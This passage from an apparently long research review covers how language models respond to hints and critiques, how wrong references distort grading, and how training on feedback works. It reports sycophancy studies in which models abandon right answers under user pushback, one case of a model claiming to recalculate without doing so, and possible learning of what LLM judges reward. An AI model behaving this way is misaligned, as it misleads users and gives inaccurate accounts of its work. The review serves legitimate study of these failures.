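Suppose h = 0.7 and f = 0.1, which are also invented figures. For every 100 answers from the solver that starts at 95%, the supervisor now comments on 3.5 wrong ones and 9.5 right ones. The solver gains 1.4 points and loses about 0.5, so the loss of 2.75 points becomes a gain of about 0.9. Nearly three quarters of the supervisor's comments are on right answers, but it still helps because the solver usually keeps a right answer. The gain would disappear if the damage rate rose above about 15%. The true damage rate could well be higher for a selective supervisor, since the right answers that look suspicious may be the ones the solver is least sure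 of.

Solvers also change some right answers when they are simply asked again, so measuring the damage from hints requires a baseline, just as measuring repair does. If the second attempt is fresh and independent, the expected share of answers corrected and the expected share of right answers lost both equal E[q(1 − q)], where q is the chance of solving a given question, so average accuracy stays the same. This may not hold for a solver that sees its first answer while revising, so experiments with dialogues need a control in which nobody objects.

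Pass@k can also understate the harm from bad critiques, because a question loses credit only if all k revised answers are wrong. This is one reason even the worst critiques in Jin and colleagues' experiment could look nearly harmless.

### Early experiments that challenged answers

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, measured what happens when a user questions every answer. In their FlipFlop experiment, a model first answered a question with a fixed set of possible labels, such as whether an argument was valid. A simulated user then questioned the answer without giving any reason, and the model confirmed or changed it. The researchers ran 67,640 such conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five wordings of the challenge. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points. These are the results for five of the models:

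| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 40.9% | 52.1% | −21.6 |
| Claude 2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | −24.8 |

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, which suggests that they could partly distinguish weak answers from sound ones. They still lost accuracy because most of their first answers were right. GPT-4 started at 88.4% accuracy. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become right, the formula would give a loss of about 5.7 points, close to the measured loss of 6.4.

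The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered the models' scores by 7.2 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. The second challenge gives no more information about the task than the first, but it suggests more strongly that the user disagrees.

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, or agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They traced it partly to the human judgments that developers use in training. People comparing two responses were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one. Models trained to predict human preferences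 also sometimes rated the sycophantic response higher.

Preference data may not be the whole explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected. Every checkpoint from a later stage did drop answers, and the first of those stages is training on example responses, which comes before any training on preferences.

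### Recent models under challenge

A bare "are you sure?" is a poor imitation of a wrong hint, which usually comes with a reason. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, used reasons without any social pressure. They first had a model write an argument for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question from MMLU. In a new session, a model answered the same question. If it was right, it read the argument, introduced only as reasoning that "supports another choice as correct", and answered again. The researchers drew 2,052 questions from all 57 subjects and turned off the models' extended reasoning. When each model faced its own arguments, it abandoned this share of its right answers:

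| Model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% |

Even the lowest of these figures exceeds the 15% at which the selective supervisor in the invented example stops helping. But the arguments were written to mislead, and a supervisor's honest mistakes might be less convincing. Argument length made little difference for most models. When models also read arguments by other models, which model was being challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, while which model wrote the argument explained only 12.0%. The risk from a bad hint therefore seems to depend much more on the solver than on the writer's skill.

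Nikeghbal and colleagues challenged only right answers, so their results don't show how often the same models would have corrected wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how often two models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones under identical pushback, such as an appeal to authority or to the user's feelings. A Qwen model gave up 41.8% of its right answers and corrected 12.5% of its wrong ones, while a Llama model gave up 43.1% and corrected 14.0%. At rates like these, objecting to every answer lowers accuracy if more than about a quarter of the first answers are right.

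Huang and Zhang (2026) report the most careful measurement on current commercial models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replay a conversation that contains a question, an answer and one line from the user, and compare it with the same conversation without the user's line. This control was necessary because, on the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers even when nobody had objected.

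For the arithmetic problems, the model has to follow a short program that updates two counters and say whether one of them passes a threshold after a given number of rounds. There are only two possible answers, so any change either corrects an error or creates one. Two Anthropic models behaved in opposite ways:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. The gap was 51 points when the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, and 65 points when the user mildly questioned the answer without naming another. The share of replies in which it visibly redid the calculation rose from 15% without an objection to between 70% and 91% for four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of those recalculations ended on the right answer.
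- **Claude Haiku 4.5** gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view, by 16.5 points. When it showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

In one exchange, Haiku had correctly worked through 54 rounds of the program. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but gave a new, wrong value without showing any calculation. Sonnet's behavior fits the result from Yen and colleagues' coding experiment, in which the same model improved a lot after learning only that its code had failed. Even a wrong objection can still help a solver that responds by checking its work.

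Huang and Zhang ran nearly all their models with visible reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum, so the same models might resist objections better if allowed to reason more. They also found that results for one kind of objection don't carry over to another. On 240 moral questions, where they measured movement rather than correctness, GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 4.7 when the user mildly disputed its answer. Haiku moved 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. The rankings of ten models under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so we can't predict how a solver will react to a particular supervisor from a single sycophancy score.

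Ideally, solvers would give way mainly when they are unsure, since those answers are more often wrong. On the moral questions, models moved about 40 points more where their own repeated answers were nearly evenly split. But in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, when the objection named an alternative, most models beyond the base stage gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

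### Whether accepting good hints means accepting bad ones

Language models can fail in opposite ways, by resisting correct feedback or by giving in to false feedback, and fixing one failure could make the other worse. Several studies from 2026 measure both failures in the same models.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four older open models the answers of six simulated colleagues, who gave no reasons. When all six agreed, the results were:

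| Model | Right answers lost, all colleagues wrong | Wrong answers corrected, all colleagues right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns: those that accepted more good advice also accepted more bad advice.

The results support the claim in the title less strongly than they first appear to. A unanimous wrong group of colleagues raised the share of right answers lost by 47.3 percentage points compared with a divided group, while a unanimous right group raised the share of wrong answers corrected by only 18.8 points. But three of the six colleagues in the divided group already gave the right answer, so the other three could add less by agreeing with them. The rates under the unanimous groups were closer, with 62.9% of right answers lost and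 51.5% of wrong ones corrected.

Colleagues who name an answer are not giving hints, since the model can simply copy them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, come closer by supplying evidence. They tested four small models on common misconceptions, little-known facts, fact-checking and word problems. If a first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If it was wrong, the model received a reference note with relevant evidence, in some runs presented as the user's own opinion:

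| Model | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by a note | Corrected when the note was a user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The order is again the same in every column. The share of right answers that Qwen3 abandoned was 56 points lower than Llama 3.2's, but the share of wrong answers it corrected with a reference note was only about 10 points lower. So one model can be much harder to mislead than another and nearly as easy to correct. All four models used a note less when it was presented as a user's opinion, which is how a human supervisor would normally give a hint.

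Ma and colleagues found that training models to withstand pressure often made them worse at using evidence. On the fact-checking questions, this training reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 abandoned right answers by 32.9 points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong ones by about 50 points. On the little-known facts, the same training improved both rates. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested seven widely used assistants on multiple-choice questions and reached the compatible conclusion that a model willing to change its answers is not necessarily selective about which corrections it accepts.

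Models seem to be more selective about hints when they have an independent way to check the answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open models answer questions and then reconsider after reading what other models supposedly thought. When a single peer was wrong, the case most like a lone supervisor, the models abandoned 11.2% of their right answers on MMLU, 36.5% on GPQA and 42.5% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that they had the least means of checking. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models kept 74.9% of their right answers on MMLU but only 17.8% on SimpleQA. When all the peers agreed on the correct answer, the models accepted it 59.6% of the time on MMLU and 94.3% on SimpleQA.

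Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts meant to make models keep their answers when challenged. On average, every prompt that clearly helped models keep right answers also made them reject more good corrections. The strongest prompt, which asked for reflection, raised the share of right answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered the share of good corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Another prompt, written specifically to avoid this trade-off, told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but it did no better.

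Asking the models to reason step by step before committing to an answer was the exception, but only in some subjects. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can work out the answer, reasoning raised the share of right answers kept from 70.7% to 77.9% and the share of wrong answers corrected from 62.9% to 72.5%. In subjects that depend on recall, reasoning changed neither share much. The researchers divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who had not seen the results sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. These results agree with Sonnet 4.6's behavior on arithmetic. They also suggest that wrong hints do the most harm on questions that neither the supervisor nor the solver can check.

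A wrong hint is more dangerous when the supervisor backs it with apparent evidence than when the supervisor just sounds sure. In the same experiment, colleagues who gave a one-line reason for their wrong answer were slightly more persuasive than those who gave none, while colleagues who said they were certain were less persuasive. In *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), simple rebuttals produced the most changes from wrong to right, and rebuttals with citations produced the most changes from right to wrong.

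### When the reference answer is wrong

An informed supervisor can still cause these problems, because the reference answers it relies on are sometimes wrong. Strong solvers now expose some of these mistakes.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working in the coding agent Codex with web access, got 49 right. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answer was right in each case.

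Astra worked without hints, so the experiment doesn't show whether wrong hints would have made it abandon correct answers. But a supervisor who relied on the original solutions would have told it, with the authority of an expert who had done the calculation, that right answers were wrong. The physicists instead checked their own work when Astra's answers differed from theirs, which is probably the better response when a solver is this accurate.

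The problem is common in physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions on which another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared to fail at every attempt. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only 4 of 152 apparent failures were the model's fault. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or automatic graders that rejected right answers. On a question about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

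A simple calculation shows why this matters more for better solvers. Suppose that a share e of the reference answers are wrong, that these errors are unrelated to the solver's, and that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong reference. Then the share of "wrong" verdicts that fall on right answers is

ae / (ae + 1 − a).

If 5% of the reference answers were wrong (an invented figure), 7% of the objections to answers from a solver with 60% accuracy would be mistaken, compared with 49% for a solver with 95% accuracy. Some of a strong model's apparent resistance to feedback may therefore be justified.

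Test suites have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the 500 in the benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other working code. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description.

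One problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires diagrams that take type hints into account. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name isn't in the description, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different name. Another problem comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its description covers only one of three bugs that the original developers had fixed together, but its tests check all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

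Faulty tests can distort the repair rate as well as the damage rate. If a script sent the Pylint failure back to a solver, the solver could pass by adding the missing name given in the error message. This would count as a successful repair even though the original program had already solved the problem. Comparisons of agents with and without a critic on SWE-bench Verified are less affected by this, as long as the critic has no access to the hidden tests, because both versions of the agent are graded by the same flawed tests.

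## Training models to use feedback

Cupiał and colleagues found that gains from feedback depend more on the solver than on the supervisor, which suggests training the solver. Training can make the solver better at using hints, which would raise its repair rate, or make its first answer right more often, so that it needs no hint. A method may achieve one without the other, since a solver may learn to follow hints closely but still make the same first mistakes, or learn the subject better but still ignore corrections.

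Scheurer, Chen and colleagues pursued the second aim in their work on learning from written feedback, published between 2022 and 2024. They had a model revise its answer after reading a critique, then trained it to give the improved answer from the original question alone. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early studies of this kind left the critique out of the training example. Later methods included it so that the model could learn how a critique leads to a correction. The survey warns that a model trained this way may also learn to follow wrong critiques.

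Most newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a checker usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Training with a supervisor who has the solution

Klissarov and colleagues first measured how well existing models use hints. They gave GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash and Flash Lite) problems from four hard sets: HardMath2 (graduate-level applied mathematics), Codeforces, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks). After each wrong answer, an informed supervisor commented and the solver tried again. Larger Gemini models generally did better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HardMath2 the latter two models started almost level, so GPT-5 gained its lead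 during the dialogue. But the experiment had no condition without hints, so GPT-5 may only be benefiting more from extra attempts.

The supervisor could be a copy of the solver, because its advantage came from seeing the solution or test results, not from greater ability. It was told to guide the solver without revealing the answer. A program searched the hints for the answer, and an LLM judge with access to the solution checked whether each hint gave it away. On average, these checks flagged 0.3% of cases.

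A hint can pass this check and still reveal part of the answer. In one published dialogue, the solver had to find how the solution of a differential equation behaves at large distances, and the right answer was 1 + 1/√(x − t). Just before finding it, the solver noted that the supervisor had asked it to reconsider solutions that approach 1, so the hint had apparently included the first term.

Klissarov and colleagues then used these dialogues to train the solver, with a method they call RL2F, short for reinforcement learning with language feedback. The solver earned a reward of 1 when it reached the right answer, which ended the dialogue, and 0 if it ran out of turns.

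They first trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, on dialogues about problems from Omni-MATH. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate written solutions or to solve problems in a single attempt. All three methods improved the first answer by similar amounts, but the copy trained on dialogues outperformed the others by a wider margin with each round of hints. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of harder mathematics problems. With hints, it did nearly as well on HardMath2 as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

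The researchers think the training made the solver more likely to change its answer in response to new information. On the differential equation, untrained Flash answered −1/(x − t) three times in a row, the last time without any reasoning. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a few pairs of dialogues in which the trained and untrained solvers received different hints.

### Transfer to other tasks

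The version of Flash trained on mathematics dialogues also made better use of hints in other subjects. These are its scores after several turns with an informed supervisor:

| Task | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.47% | 20.47% | 23.56% |
| Codeforces | 33.33% | 32.77% | 37.03% |
| Linguini | 42.00% | 42.35% | 56.00% |
| Average | 31.93% | 31.86% | 38.86% |

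Training on single attempts made almost no difference on these tasks, so extra practice in mathematics does not by itself explain the improvement. However, two thirds of the average gain comes from Linguini, and the other two tasks improved by only 3 to 4 points.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested the model on ten tasks with several turns but no supervisor. In a maze or a word game, for example, the solver learns only what happens after each move:

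| Task | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Connect Wall (grouping related words) | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Circuit decoding | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Twenty questions | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Wordle | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Poker | 36.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Movie recommendations | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
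| Word chaining | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

The average of these scores rose from 48.8 to 53.5 with training on dialogues. The paper reports averages of 46.92 and 51.65, which do not match the rows of its own table, but the gain is nearly the same. The first three tasks in the table account for more than four fifths of the gain, and most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance.

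The score on Aider Polyglot fell by 2.7 points after training on dialogues and by 9.2 after training on single attempts. Training on mathematics alone may have weakened the model's code editing, and the dialogues may have limited the harm. Learning to use hints better in mathematics does not necessarily make a model a better coding assistant.

### Learning to write the supervisor's critique

In another version of the training, the solver also learned to predict the supervisor's critiques. The supervisor had the solution when it wrote them, but the solver had only the problem and the failed attempts, so it had to learn what tends to be wrong with such answers. Afterwards, a single model could answer a problem, criticise its answer and revise it without a separate supervisor.

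Klissarov and colleagues report that this model improved even more with its own critiques than a model did with hints from the informed supervisor. This is surprising because only the supervisor had the solution. Cupiał and colleagues, by contrast, found that an untrained model's feedback on its own work adds little to revising without guidance. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from an informed critic keeps the model from getting stuck in a loop of its own biased feedback.

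The practical value of this result depends on when the exchange stops. In their tests of untrained models, the researchers counted a problem as solved once any answer up to that turn was right, so later mistakes did not lower the score. If they scored self-correction the same way, the result shows that the model can find right answers, but not that it can identify when to keep them.

They leave open whether training a model to accept feedback also encourages sycophancy. The training design gives some reason for concern, because the supervisor comments only on wrong answers and always has the solution. Accepting its criticism is therefore almost always the right response, and the solver never practices defending a right answer against a bad hint.

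### Being right without a hint

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use feedback during training to improve answers that the solver will later have to give without any. Each training exchange has two turns:

1. The solver reads a question x₀ and writes an answer y₀, which earns a reward r₀.
2. A supervisor writes a critique c₀.
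3. The solver reads the question, its answer and the critique, and writes a new answer y₁, which earns a reward r₁.

A solver trained to maximise the expected value of r₀ + r₁ can increase this sum by getting better at revision alone, but the researchers want a higher r₀. This happened with Llama 3.1 8B on Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying. Training on both rewards raised its accuracy after a critique from 11.9% to 63.6%, but its first answers were right 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than after training on single attempts (37.3%).

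Their first remedy, self-distillation, uses the revised answer as an example of a good first answer. Training changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(r₁ − average r₀) × ∇ log p(y₁ | x₀).

The last factor is the direction that makes the revised answer, y₁, more likely as a reply to the question alone. Training makes y₁ more likely if it received a higher reward than the solver's first attempts usually do, and less likely otherwise. The solver is instructed not to mention the critique in its revision, so that the text also makes sense as a first answer.

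Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts, instead of the revised answers as is usual, lets the solver learn even when every revised answer is right. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after a critique. The average revised reward is then 1, so subtracting it would give every revised answer a weight of zero, and the solver would learn nothing. The average first reward is 0.25, so subtracting that gives each revised answer a weight of 0.75.

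This method has a known bias because the solver wrote y₁ after seeing the critique and might rarely write it without one. An exact correction would multiply each update by the ratio p(y₁ | x₀) / p(y₁ | x₀, y₀, c₀). On AIME problems, the average logarithm of this ratio was about 142, which makes the correction too erratic to use. The researchers left it out, which made training more stable and improved the results.

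Their other remedy, feedback modelling, rewards both answers but also trains the solver to predict the critique, much as in RL2F. This helps most when right answers are rare. Before training, Llama solved about one in a thousand of the Binary Matrix puzzles, which ask for distances on a grid, so almost every attempt earned no reward. But each failure came with a critique that the model could learn from.

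These are the shares of first answers that were right after training, with no feedback at test time:

| Task | Untrained | Trained on single attempts | Trained on both rewards | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
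| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Binary Matrix is an exception, because training on both rewards was enough to fix the first answers too. The largest gains over single attempts were on the three puzzles, where the same program generated the training and test questions. Gains on real competition problems were smaller, ranging from 2 to 8 points on MATH-500, depending on the method and training set, and reaching at most 3 points on AIME.

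Feedback modelling also seems to have made the solver better at using critiques. On MATH-500, the reported accuracies imply that the untrained model corrected about 33% of its wrong answers after a critique and the trained model 47%, even though the errors the trained model still made were probably harder. There is no baseline for how often each model corrects its answers when it retries without a critique, so some of the difference may come from better second attempts in general.

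The supervisor in these experiments was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as the solver. Its instructions did not include the right answer, but it could probably solve many of the problems itself. Song and colleagues present critiques as easier to produce than full solutions. That is plausible when people write the critiques, but a large model can write a solution about as easily as a critique.

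### Feedback only when every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback more selectively. The solver writes eight answers to each question, and a supervisor, GPT-4o, gives feedback only if all eight are wrong. When some are right, ordinary reinforcement learning can compare them with the wrong ones, but when all eight are wrong they earn the same reward and the solver learns nothing. The supervisor then summarises what went wrong and suggests how to fix it. The solver writes eight new answers with this advice placed inside its reasoning, and gets a second round of advice if they all fail again.

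The model's parameters change only if the checker finds a right answer. If some of the new answers are right, training compares them with the wrong ones in the same group. If all of them are right, it compares them with the previous eight failures. A bad critique can therefore waste computation, but it can't make the method reward an answer the checker rejects.

Li and colleagues trained two solvers on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them without feedback on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average scores were:

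| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without feedback | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| Feedback modelling | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's answers | 44.1% | 66.2% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

Feedback modelling did little better than training without feedback, and slightly worse on Qwen2.5, which conflicts with the results of Song and colleagues. The two experiments used different solvers and supervisors, and here the developers of a competing method ran feedback modelling, so the comparison doesn't show which result is more typical. Imitating GPT-4o, a stronger model, achieved most of MulFeRL's gain with roughly the same number of calls to GPT-4o. Using its critiques instead of copying its answers added about 2 points.

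In this experiment, the supervisor did not have to be stronger than the solver, but a clearly weaker one did not help, even with a checker to discard its failures. Training Qwen3 4B without feedback gave an average of 61.2%. The average was 65.6% when a frozen copy of the same model wrote the feedback, and 61.3% when the smaller Qwen3-1.7B wrote it.

### Learning to try again

Models that seem to learn from hints may partly be learning to make a different second attempt. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, without hints. The model got between one and five attempts at each question, and after a wrong answer it was told only that the answer was wrong. It earned the full reward if any attempt succeeded.

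Across five benchmarks, a second attempt raised this model's accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%. The same model trained on single attempts improved from 42.3% to 43.2%. The first model corrected about 13% of its wrong answers, and the one trained on single attempts corrected less than 2%.

For example, in one of the published dialogues, the model had to find a number c. It considered 140/3 and 14, and chose 140/3. When it learned that this was wrong, it gave the correct answer, 14. Switching to its only other candidate took no new insight into the problem.

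RL2F's dialogues also give the solver this kind of practice, since every hint comes after a wrong answer and tells the solver it was wrong. The comparisons with single attempts and written solutions don't separate the effect of this practice from the effect of the hints' content. Separating them would require a comparison with a solver trained on equally long dialogues whose feedback contained no hints.

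Other studies have run such controls, and their results suggest that the content of the feedback matters. Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, trained Llama models to write text under constraints, such as finishing a sentence in exactly four words with "first" as the last one. A program counted the words and reported what was wrong, and the researchers rewarded the model for its best score among up to four attempts. When they replaced the report with "Your output is incorrect. Please try again.", the trained model did considerably worse, though still better than an untrained model given the same message. Song and colleagues also got worse results overall when they replaced critiques with a verdict alone during training.

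Li and colleagues trained some solvers with full comments and others with bare verdicts, then tested both with one retry after a bare verdict. Qwen2.5 scored 47.3% after training with full comments and 43.1% after training with verdicts. For Qwen3, the scores were 69.1% and 64.4%. Training with full comments therefore raised scores by more than 4 points over training with verdicts, even though the solvers got only verdicts at test time.

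### Whether trained solvers accept wrong feedback

MulFeRL has the same feature that raises concerns about sycophancy in RL2F, because its supervisor comments only on failures during training. Li and colleagues tested the trained solvers with misleading comments. They reversed the verdict on each answer and had the supervisor write its comments accordingly, so that it criticised right answers and endorsed wrong ones. The solvers then had one chance to revise. Average accuracy was:

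| Solver and training | No feedback | Good comments | Comments based on a reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, without feedback | 39.6% | 43.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MulFeRL | 46.3% | 51.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, without feedback | 61.2% | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, MulFeRL | 68.4% | 72.1% | 66.2% |

Misleading comments lowered the scores of the MulFeRL solvers by 2.5 and 2.2 points, and those of solvers trained without feedback by 1.9 and 2.5 points. These differences are within the variation between runs, so MulFeRL training does not seem to have made the solvers much easier to mislead, although they gained slightly more from good comments than the other solvers did.

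This result offers limited reassurance because corrected mistakes can offset lost right answers in average accuracy, which therefore doesn't show how many right answers the solvers abandoned. The test also had only one round of comments and no insistent user, and nobody appears to have run a similar test on models trained with RL2F.

### What it means for the skill to generalise

Klissarov and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid subjective scoring. They call the skill general because practice in mathematics carried over to programming contests, visual patterns and unfamiliar languages. A program can mark all of these, and the informed supervisor relied on a correct answer or a test suite to write its hints. The results don't show that the solver would make good use of comments on a legal argument, where the supervisor might be wrong and nobody could mark the revision.

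The transfer that Bezalel and colleagues found has the same limit. They trained on five kinds of writing task and tested on four others, which included making a word from given letters and grouping students according to their preferences. Success on the new tasks rose from 55.4% to 58.5% for Llama 2, which had up to 10 attempts, and from 84.2% to 85.2% for Llama 3, which had up to 20.

One of the training tasks was to continue a story, and a program scored the stories too. It required that no sequence of four words or word parts be repeated and that a measure of similarity between the opening and the continuation exceed 0.3, so a dull or senseless story could pass.

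Song and colleagues went further and trained on creative writing with LLM judges in place of a checker. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on LitBench, a collection of stories, and tested it on new LitBench prompts. They also tested it on WritingBench, which has 1,000 writing tasks in fields such as business, law and education. For WritingBench, GPT-4.1 mini applied a list of criteria written for each task. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

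| Method | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| Trained on single attempts | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| Trained on both rewards | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Better instructions, model unchanged | 8.25 | 5.30 |
| Self-distillation | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Feedback modelling | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Both methods that learn from critiques did better than the alternatives on both tests. But self-distillation gained 4.6 points on LitBench and only 1.0 on WritingBench, where the tasks were broader. Feedback Descent, which only rewrites the instructions given to the model, nearly doubled the LitBench score but lowered the WritingBench score, perhaps because instructions tuned for stories don't suit business writing. Even so, it raised the LitBench score without changing the model's parameters, so some of the 4.6-point gain from training may also come from learning what the judge scores highly. Ratings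 by human readers would help to show whether it does.

This problem is harder to detect when a model provides both the reward and the feedback. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a model for both when training models to imitate how people behave. It trains the solver simultaneously on two separate aims, answering well without feedback and improving its answer when it gets some. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training may reinforce the biases of models used as judges and critics.

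Models can also be trained on feedback without a reward. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did this with 14,000 real conversations between users and chatbots. In one of their illustrations, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. As in on-policy critique distillation, training moves the model towards what it would have written if it had seen the complaint, which makes extra words less likely in future answers. But this method has no filter to keep only feedback that leads to right answers.

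After this training, Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five reported measures. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers, but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers show that, under idealised assumptions, the method makes answers more satisfying to the user who gave the feedback. A satisfying answer can still be wrong, and a user who wrongly objects to a right answer would push the model away from it. The researchers also found that the method largely disregards irrelevant follow-up messages, but a mistaken correction is relevant, so this finding gives little reason to think the method would disregard one.

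## Working sessions with real and simulated users

In most experiments on hints, the solver gets one complete question and someone knows the right answer. A person in a long session with a coding agent usually starts without a complete request or a known answer. They add requirements gradually, often after seeing a draft and realising what they forgot to ask for. They may not know what is wrong with the draft, or that anything is. Each revision also changes a program that already does some things correctly, so fixing one fault can break something that worked.

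### Hints and missing requirements

In these sessions, a user's correction can either hint at an error, such as a program crashing on empty input, or add a requirement missing from the original request. If the user never mentioned units and then says that distances should be in kilometres, even a perfect solver would have needed that message.

Gains that come from users filling in what their requests left out provide little evidence about scalable oversight. People can know what they want from a task without being skilled at it, so these gains would be just as large for a user who couldn't recognise any bugs. Evidence for scalable oversight would have to show that people can find errors in work they could not do themselves.

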